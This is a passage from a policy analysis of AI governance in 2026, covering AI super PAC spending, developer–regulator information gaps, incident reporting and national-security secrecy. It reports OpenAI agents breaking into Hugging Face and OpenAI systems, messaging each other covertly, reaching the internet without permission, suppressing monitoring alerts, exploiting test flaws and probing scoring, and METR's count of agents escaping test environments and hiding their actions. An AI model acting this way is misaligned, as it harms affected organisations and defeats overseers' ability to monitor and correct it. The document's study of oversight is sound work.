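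| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Official filings show that a few people paid for most of Leading the Future. Its super PAC raised $50.3 million in 2025, the news site NOTUS reported, and $50 million of that came in equal parts from four people: the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife Anna. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). The Brockmans gave as individuals,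 so OpenAI can say that this was not company money, but legislators will probably remember that Greg Brockman is its president.

Public First's funding is harder to trace because the non-profit at its centre need not name its donors. By April 2026, Public First had more than $50 million, and the only disclosed donation was $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). At least $30 million had therefore come from donors the public could not identify. Leading the Future also has a non-profit arm that need not name its donors. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from federal records that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules, and Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's questions.

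The two totals in the table are not directly comparable. A tracker run by Citation Needed puts Leading the Future's reported spending for or against candidates at $37.3 million, not $54 million, probably because the larger figure includes other kinds of spending. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, the two networks together spent $50.7 million on the primaries. UA.News puts Leading the Future's share at $27.4 million, which would leave a roughly equal amount, about $23 million, for Public First.

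The number of winners is a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races. The riskier bets mostly failed. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed were defeated. The largest of those bets was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points. A general swing to the Democrats probably explains much of this, so the losses don't prove that voters were punishing candidates for their AI backing.

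Wiener, who wrote one of the two state laws, won a seat in Congress. Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him. Bores, who wrote the other, lost his Democratic primary in June. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) says that Big Tech's money "buried" him, but according to NDTV Profit's figures, the AI group supporting him spent almost twice as much as the one opposing him. He may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI, and he told Sledge that the spending had drawn attention to the issue.

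Political spending can also influence legislators without winning an election. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, argues in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* that Leading the Future aimed to frighten legislators away from AI safety altogether. When a network attacks one sponsor of a bill and keeps a large reserve, other potential sponsors have reason to worry that they could be attacked too. Leading the Future still had $31 million in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and $34 million across its network in its last report before the election.

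People usually cite cryptocurrency as the precedent. According to an article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office, the industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, and Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar. This sequence suggests that the spending influenced Congress, but Congress might have passed the law anyway, which is the weakness Carpenter warns about in this kind of evidence.

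Deterrence is hard to measure because it results in bills that nobody introduces. A vote on preemption in the new Congress would provide a practical test. If members who received Leading the Future's money support overriding state laws more often than similar members of the same party who received none, that would be some evidence of influence, though the network may simply have given to people who already agreed with it. The same test applies to the candidates whom Public First helped to elect. Anthropic has also paid to help choose the legislators who will regulate it, and its preference for stricter rules does not remove that conflict of interest.

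## What developers know that regulators and the public do not

Legislators depend on developers for many of the facts they need to write safety rules, and regulators need the same facts to enforce them. Information asymmetry is the gap between what developers know about their systems and what regulators and the public can find out. Defenders of the present arrangement think developers should lead because they know more, while critics think the gap prevents anyone else from checking them. The gap exists partly because outsiders lack the skill to understand the information they have, and partly because developers withhold information from them.

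| What outsiders may not know about | Who usually knows | What a regulator lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | The developer's researchers and any testers it invites | Permission to test, then skilled staff and enough computing power |
| Internal deployment (AI agents doing the company's own work) | The teams that use the agents | Permission |
| Training methods, including what behaviour the training rewards | The teams that train the model | Permission and skill |
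| Failed tests | Safety staff and some managers | Mostly permission, since a failed test is often easy to understand |
| Near misses | Whoever was on duty | Permission, and often any idea that something happened |

Much of what outsiders know about these matters comes from the companies or from leaks. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their test environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Outsiders could not easily have discovered either fact. The public learned from a newspaper that GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly in internal tests.

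A regulator that can't interpret a test needs better staff, and another thousand pages from the developer might only make things worse. Even expert staff need a legal right or a contract to see a test that the developer keeps private. Companies are often right that officials do not understand AI very well, but that doesn't justify withholding a failed test from them.

Dickinson argues that legislators should show restraint because they cannot gather the detailed, changing information they would need to regulate a new technology well. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner could collect knowledge spread across a whole society. Wei and colleagues recommend instead that governments and civil society build up their own technical expertise. Dickinson's argument works well for predicting how people will use AI, but less well for failed tests and near misses,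 because a few companies already have those on file.

### Why a biased expert conveys less

Even a well-staffed regulator must decide how much to believe of what a developer chooses to say. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) provides the standard economic model of this problem. In the model, an expert knows a fact and a listener must act on the expert's word. The expert can say anything without penalty, and the listener cannot check it.

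Suppose the fact is a new model's safety, *s*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (far too dangerous to release) to 1 (safe for any use). A regulator chooses how much freedom to give the developer, *d*, also from 0 to 1, and wants it to match *s*. The developer wants slightly more freedom, *s* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The regulator loses (*d* − *s*)² and the developer loses (*d* − *s* − *b*)², so large mistakes are much worse than small ones.

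If the regulator believed any number it heard and *b* were 0.1, the developer of a model at 0.5 would claim 0.6. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, the developer would then add more, and exact numbers would soon mean nothing. Crawford and Sobel showed that only vague messages, each covering a range of values, can remain credible. The most distinct messages the developer can credibly send is the largest whole number *N* for which

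2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With *b* = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so two is the limit. The developer can in effect say only "dangerous" or "fairly safe", with the dividing line at 0.3. A regulator who hears "dangerous" knows the model is between 0 and 0.3 and chooses the midpoint, 0.15. A regulator who hears "fairly safe" chooses 0.65, the midpoint between 0.3 and 1. If the model is exactly at 0.3, the developer would like a decision of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Below 0.3 it does better by saying "dangerous", and above 0.3 by saying "fairly safe", so it has no reason to lie.

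If *b* is 0.25 or more, the developer can't credibly say anything. A developer with a bias of 0.25 wants a decision of 0.25 even when its model is as dangerous as possible. If it admits this danger, the regulator chooses 0, and if it says nothing useful, the regulator chooses 0.5, the middle of the scale. Both are 0.25 away from what the developer wants, so it gains nothing by admitting the danger.

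In the example with *b* = 0.1, a warning is more informative than a reassurance, because "dangerous" narrows the model's safety to a range 0.3 wide, while "fairly safe" narrows it only to a range 0.7 wide. Not being believed also hurts the developer, whose average loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if the regulator knew the truth. A developer that doesn't yet know how its tests will turn out therefore has a selfish reason to accept outside checks that would make its claims credible.

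In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan extended the model to two experts who both know the truth and speak one after the other. The listener never gains by consulting both if they are biased in the same direction, but always does if they are biased in opposite directions. Asking both Google and OpenAI about a rule that each wants to loosen may therefore add little, while an expert who would prefer a stricter rule could add a lot. But that expert must know what the developers know. A campaign group can't correct a misleading account of test results it hasn't seen, so inviting it to a hearing achieves little unless it also gets access to the results.

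The model fits AI policy badly in several ways. Developers can face fines for false statements in California, outsiders can check some of their claims, and developers can lose the trust of officials they deal with repeatedly. These conditions should make real conversations more informative than the model predicts. But a regulator rarely knows the size of a company's bias, and Cain's experiments with coin jars suggest that people discount biased advice too little even when they know about the bias. The model also assumes that the expert knows the truth, though OpenAI did not know it for much of July 2026.

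### What OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack

The table shows who learned what about the July attack. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The Next Web describes the 27 June alert, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes OpenAI's 17 July message.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
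|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff on call decided the test could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, but the leaders handling it did not know about the agents' message board |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in, without knowing whose it was |
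| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its own agents to the break-in, after an alert the day before |
| 21 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its full report |

The main attack began on 11 July, and Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face who was responsible. By then Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But according to OpenAI's dates, the company discovered its role only a day before disclosing it, so a strict reporting deadline would hardly have helped.

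The earlier warnings are a better example of asymmetric information. OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble in late May, about three months before the company published its report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or didn't act on, and OpenAI concedes that some "could have triggered an earlier response". If developers had to report near misses, a regulator might have asked in June why the test was still running. But it might also have received hundreds of harmless alerts and, like the staff on call, seen no reason to intervene.

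Some of the information gap was inside OpenAI. If a regulator had questioned the leaders of the security response on 5 July, their honest answer could have been badly incomplete because another team knew more. Regulators may therefore learn more from the people who run the tests than from executives.

The early public accounts also needed correcting. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, later found that the models already had a way to produce answers and were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at AI companies were asking for more details within three days, and OpenAI promised a report but gave no date. On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had also used four accounts on four other services. This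 suggests that legislators should be slow to base a rule on a company's first statement. It doesn't show that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, since first accounts of complicated accidents are often wrong.

### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, to investigate. It limited the investigation to the week of the attack and let three researchers read the agents' logs only in its offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The article is a reprint from The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright. The researchers spent six days in the offices in total and did not learn about the complex way the agents had organised themselves until the last day.

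After the attack on Hugging Face, the agents also broke into part of OpenAI's computer systems. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thinks this second break-in was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was, but it fell outside the agreed scope. OpenAI's own report covered the full two months in less depth. Forlini notes that it left out the instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents.

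The investigators were limited by the amount of material as well as by permission. They had more than 1,000 extremely long transcripts to study and relied heavily on AI systems to read them. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said these systems were "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. More time would have helped, but a regulator with unlimited access would have had the same difficulty. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said there were no good ways yet to understand many agents working together, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

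METR thinks investigators of a serious incident should be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). They could then find out whether particular training had caused the behaviour and whether the company's fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a shorter investigation could establish the basic facts first. OpenAI did provide transcripts that included the agents' reasoning and let the investigators talk to staff, which METR called an excellent precedent.

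Companies have legitimate reasons for some secrecy, especially since METR also works with their rivals. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, replied that outside experts can examine nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also care about intellectual property. Confidentiality agreements could protect trade secrets, but they wouldn't justify excluding an entire week of an incident from the review.

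In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that Transluce may have access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance. OpenAI will also choose which staff Apollo can speak to. This could matter a great deal, because in July the people who had seen the early warnings were not in charge of the response.

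Apollo's terms for publishing its findings are more generous. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. But Apollo cannot publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes these terms and welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise.

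### The Australian Medicare portal and incident reporting

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Documents released to the Australian parliament show how slowly the news spread. The table is based on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and uses Canberra dates.

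| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 days |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia, which runs Medicare, had OpenAI's email, but the Prime Minister's office had not heard | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had learned to inform people sooner, "even with partial information". He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI told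 the inquiry it would welcome mandatory reporting.

A deadline would have shortened the middle stage. If Australia had required a report within 72 hours, as New York will, OpenAI would have had to send its email by 15 August. A 15-day limit like California's would have given it until 27 August. Both deadlines would have applied only if the law had made this kind of breach reportable.

No such deadline would have shortened the first stage, because it would have started only when OpenAI discovered the breach. Such deadlines also give companies a reason not to look for breaches. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it reviewed billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. The week before the inquiry's hearing, it said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on such reviews, and it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. A company that kept no logs would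 have had nothing to report and might have looked safer. A reporting law should therefore also require developers to monitor their agents and keep the records.

Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had found no incidents involving Australian government websites. This may well be true, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company had no incidents or hasn't found them.

The problem at the last stage was mainly where OpenAI sent its warning. It wrote to an address for tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia noticed the email almost 36 hours later during a daily check. A dedicated government contact for AI incidents would be a cheap remedy. The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. A government can have its own reasons for delay, so a law that requires developers to report only to officials might still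 leave the public uninformed.

U.S. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants Congress to require companies to report incidents like the Hugging Face attack. He said he believed the attack was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. States had begun to require some reports, but no federal law gave officials complete information.

### Testing by government institutes

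Britain's AI Security Institute and the US government's CAISI test some models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. They employ specialists, which partly solves the skill problem, although the public may learn little from classified tests. When OpenAI explained its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, it cited the British institute's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to carry out long cyber operations. The British government therefore already had good evidence of what such models could do.

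Testing before release would have missed the model mainly responsible for the attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it. An agreement could also cover internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a report in May 2026. The report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what they had done. The report was an impressive result for a voluntary arrangement, and regulators could have used it as a warning two months before the attack.

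But a developer can refuse the next request, perhaps when it has the most to hide. An institute that knows this may hesitate to publish a harsh finding. METR and Redwood acknowledged in their report on the July attack that their work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". A government institute without legal powers depends on companies in much the same way.

### Powers to demand information

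Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. A developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

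The Next Web points out that the act's duty to report serious incidents begins when a developer places a model on the market, so it may not cover the internal model behind most of the July attack. The duty may cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and which OpenAI had released by late August. Legislators could cover internal models by making the duty begin when a developer starts to train a model or use it internally.

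The power to demand documents works best when officials already know what to ask for, and it can be slow. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI. On 16 November he sued the company, alleging that it had "misled and endangered the public" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

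California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. The complaint says OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and notified the affected organisations, and that it would continue to cooperate. It also said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. No court has yet tested these claims. If Bonta's account is right, the subpoenas gave California little information that wasn't already public.

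### Whistleblowers and independent researchers

Employees can tell a regulator what to ask for. In Krishna and Morgan's terms, they have the developer's knowledge without necessarily sharing its bias. They can also report that a near miss happened, which a subpoena or a pre-release test is unlikely to reveal.

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation (Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). A week later Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang published a letter to OpenAI's safety committee. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong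 or put anything in writing. He also wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He believed OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason.

Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that he denied leaking intellectual property, and that the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reported that all three fired researchers also denied being the source of The Information's article about security concerns.

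OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described, that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it had never fired anyone for doing so. It also said it remained committed to working with outside assessors and was finalising their contracts. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints the full statement, which does not specify what information the researchers mishandled.

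Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it could not publish without exposing the same sensitive information or the researchers' private affairs, or it may have punished people for being too open. Either way, colleagues who deal with outside investigators now have a reason to say less, unless OpenAI tells them clearly which conversations are allowed.

California's act protects employees who report certain serious safety concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person inside the company. It does not appear to protect those who report them to a private non-profit such as METR. Legislators could extend the protection to employees who report to evaluators approved by a public authority, and require those evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential. They could also require a company that dismisses a safety researcher to give its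 reasons in writing to a regulator, who could examine the reasons without publishing any trade secrets.

Independent researchers need a different kind of protection. They can study only released models, usually through accounts the developer can close if their tests break its terms of use. A legal safe harbour would stop a developer from suing or banning researchers who test a model in good faith and report flaws responsibly. This would help them check claims about products already on sale, but it would not have helped them learn anything about the internal model that attacked Hugging Face.

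## National security as a reason to limit who takes part

Companies and officials sometimes cite national security as a reason to keep outsiders out of AI policymaking. They tend not to distinguish between three claims: that some findings are dangerous to publish, that rivalry with China leaves no time for slow procedure, and that AI is a strategic asset for government and developers to manage together. Each claim, if true, would justify quite different measures.

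| Claim | What it would justify | Whom it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Some findings are dangerous to publish | Withholding those findings, at least for a while | Anyone who has no need to see them or no duty to keep them secret |
| Rivalry with China leaves no time | Short deadlines | People who cannot respond quickly, often because their organisations are small |
| AI is a strategic asset | Sharing intelligence with developers and guarding models against theft | Foreigners and people without a security clearance, while the work is secret |

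Only the claim that AI is a strategic asset gives developers a special place in the discussion, because they own the asset. But governments rarely let the owners of a vital military technology decide for themselves what is safe, so the more strategic AI is, the stronger the case for public control of the companies.

### When findings are dangerous to publish

The case for secrecy is strongest for tests of what a model can do in a cyberattack. To show that a model can break into a network, testers record each step it took and how they got past the model's safeguards. Anyone who reads the full record can try the same steps. Suppose the model found a flaw in software that 10,000 organisations use, and 200 of them install the fix each day. If the testers wait 40 days to publish, attackers will have 2,000 possible targets instead of 10,000.

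The British AI Security Institute's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol and the attack on Hugging Face made this danger much less hypothetical in 2026. Findings about biological weapons may need to stay secret longer, because a software update can't protect people from a new pathogen.

But secrecy seems better at delaying the spread of an idea than at stopping it, which supports delaying publication more than withholding research permanently. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that they disagree about secrecy. Katja Grace concludes that the physicist Leo Szilard had at best limited success when he urged colleagues to keep research on nuclear fission secret before the atomic bomb existed. Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, and expects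 that AI developers with equally tight security would still have rivals close behind.

### The race with China

"The risk of not being first is high," Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told The Wall Street Journal, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. He thinks being first would also help the United States deal with AI's dangers. This argument is serious because American safety norms would not restrain a hostile government that had the strongest AI, and the American lead may be short. If the lead is only about four months, as Mozilla's estimate for open-weight models suggests, it could easily end before a rule that took two years to write was finished.

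The argument supports quick procedures, but these can still be open to outsiders. In early 2025 the White House gave the public 37 days to comment on its planned AI Action Plan, and the House Science Committee (2026) cites a count of more than 10,000 comments. Commenting is much less than having a real part in the decision, but the response shows that outsiders can meet a short deadline.

A close race may even be a reason for more checking. Hatz describes a theoretical model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety work can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. In this model, the danger is particularly high when competitors are closely matched. An outsider who can see whether developers ran their tests is especially useful in such a race.

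### What developers asked for

Developers' own comments on the Action Plan show that the national security argument can be extended even to copyright. OpenAI wrote that it was a matter of national security to apply fair use, a US copyright rule that allows some copying without permission, to AI training. If officials accept this, they may come to see authors who want payment as an obstacle to national defence. Google also asked for copyright exceptions, but warned that export controls could burden American cloud companies.

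Anthropic asked for government testing of models for national security risks, stricter export controls on AI chips, classified channels between developers and intelligence agencies, and faster security clearances for company staff. The channels and clearances make sense for passing on warnings about spies. But they would also give developers a kind of access to officials that their critics don't have, unless the government cleared some independent experts too.

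The dispute over chips shows that companies can draw opposite conclusions from the same national interest. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that export bans push Chinese customers towards Chinese chipmakers and weaken America's position. Each view suits the company that holds it, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with developers who would buy them.

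Officials could better judge whether a company's national security concerns are sincere by asking what it has given up because of them. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its models to Chinese-controlled companies, which an executive said would cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That decision makes Anthropic's concern about national security more credible, though it doesn't show that chip controls work.

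Appeals to the national interest are fairly common in the press. Birhane and colleagues labelled 100 news articles and judged that 49 contained at least one argument serving to justify capture. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. "National interest", which covers phrases such as "the AI race", ranked third and appeared in 12 to 15.

This count shows that people often make the argument publicly, but a truthful warning about China would count the same as a cynical one. Of the 75 Reuters articles, 33 came from the first three months of 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek had just released a model that drew heavy news coverage to the race. The figure might have been lower in a quieter period.

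### Who was in the room in 2026

The White House Accord came out of a late-September meeting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) lists Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and AI executives as participants, but nobody from a consumer group, union or university.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for AI. He said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026) and has 120 days to advise the president. The table shows how it divided the work, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, which draws on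 an official account of the first meeting and an interview with Clayton.

| Work | Led by |
|---|---|
| Whole task force | Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence |
| Reporting of incidents and response to them | Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of technology |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson, chair of the FTC |
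| Carrying out the White House Accord | Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director |
| Study of AI risks | David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser |

Most of these people are officials. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm before he joined the government. None of the leaders comes from the Commerce Department, where CAISI tests models. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists two outside participants, Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

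The White House, as quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, says the task force "will engage with" developers, consumer protection groups, civil liberties advocates and law enforcement agencies, among others. Neither this list nor Trump's mentions independent AI researchers, though both may be incomplete. Unlike the consumer groups, developers also have an accord with the White House and a working group to carry it out.

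The risk study has a clearer conflict of interest. The task force commissioned it from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs with Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. *Trump recruits tech titans for AI advisory council* lists Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Huang and Google co-founder Sergey Brin among the members. NTD's *Trump Appoints Major Tech Leaders to White House Council* also lists Marc Andreessen, who helped fund Leading the Future.

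At least 11 of the council's first 13 members founded, run or invest in technology or energy companies. AIP, a physics organisation, found the membership more narrowly focused on technology development than before. In March Sacks said the council's recommendations would "ensure that America leads—and wins" in AI.

People with large stakes in AI companies will therefore help advise the president on how dangerous AI is. They know the industry, and the White House planned to appoint more members. But national security can't explain why they were chosen, because a university biologist can hold a security clearance as easily as a chip executive can.

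The task force may still recommend rules that developers dislike. Its charter proposes examining whether the law should require developers to report security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times. Clayton said the public wants to know that "the government is the cop on the beat". But the task force did not discuss new laws at its first meeting, and officials told The Wall Street Journal that risk would still be managed mainly through industry.

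Government security work has included a wider group before. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security appointed a 22-member board on AI safety and security that included civil rights leaders and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, as well as Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Huang. Company executives were still in the majority. The Trump administration ended the memberships of the department's advisory committees in January 2025.

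### The Atomic Energy Commission

The task force's job is both to keep America ahead in AI and to report on AI's dangers. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a similar double role in nuclear power. Congress created it in 1946 to take over the army's atomic programme, and made most information about nuclear weapons, materials and power secret by default. A 1954 law allowed private companies to own reactors, relaxed some of the secrecy, and required the AEC to both encourage the new industry and regulate its safety.

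In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published an estimate that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. Several years later it had researchers update the estimate for the larger reactors that companies were planning, and some of their figures reached 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not publish the update, and it released the papers only in 1973, after critics threatened to sue for them. Releasing the papers earlier would have alarmed people who lived near planned reactors but done little to help anyone build a bomb.

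Outsiders also helped improve a safety rule. In 1971 small-scale tests raised doubts about the emergency systems meant to cool a reactor after a pipe broke. The AEC held public hearings, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an independent group, questioned witnesses and used internal documents to show that some of the AEC's own experts shared the doubts. At the end of 1973 the AEC tightened its rules. The agency already had the knowledge it needed, and the outsiders mainly made that knowledge harder to ignore.

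Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. It gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research, promotion and weapons to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, so the people who licensed reactors no longer had to promote them. But most of the regulatory staff moved over from the AEC, and the presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that some of the old promotional attitude remained. The split also left nuclear weapons plants without an outside safety regulator. The Department of Energy continued to judge the safety of its own plants, largely in secret, and in the 1980s the public learned that several were badly contaminated.

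The comparison with AI fails in an important respect. Splitting the AEC removed a conflict of interest inside the government, which had invented the technology and owned the nuclear materials. Private companies develop frontier AI, so their conflict would remain even if different agencies promoted and regulated AI. Hatz lists other differences that scholars have raised: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, and experts disagree more about its risks.

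AI also differs from nuclear power in a way that favours secrecy. Engineers could argue in public about a reactor's cooling system without teaching anyone to build a bomb, but a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network may help an attacker.

CAISI is a closer parallel. In 2025 the Commerce Department asked it to test models for national security risks and to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. An office with both jobs could hesitate to publish a finding that foreign regulators might use against an American developer.

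### Keeping secrets without excluding outsiders

Even if some facts must stay secret, that doesn't require excluding outsiders, because a security clearance lets the government trust a person with secrets no matter who employs them.

Congress used this distinction in 1988, when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to review the weapons plants. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party, and none may have a significant financial tie to the Department of Energy or its contractors. The board and its staff can see classified material. The board can't order a plant to close, but it publishes recommendations that the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject.

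Britain has a similar arrangement for terrorism law. An independent reviewer, usually a barrister, sees secret intelligence and writes reports that the government must put before Parliament. For AI, a reviewer with security clearance could read every transcript from a cyber test and tell the public whether the developer's summary was fair.

The main weakness of relying on cleared reviewers is that the government chooses whom to clear and may be able to dismiss them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programmes, leaving it with too few members to take formal decisions. Fixed terms and protection from dismissal would help, if the courts upheld them. Cleared reviewers also can't fully explain their conclusions in public, so people have to trust them to some extent.

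Different people can also see different parts of the same evidence. For a cyber test, such tiered access might look like this:

| Material | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Test method, overall result and the developer's decision | Everyone | When the developer releases the model |
| Full transcripts | Cleared independent reviewers | Immediately |
| Unrepaired software flaws | The software's makers, a few officials and the reviewers | Immediately; everyone else after the repair |
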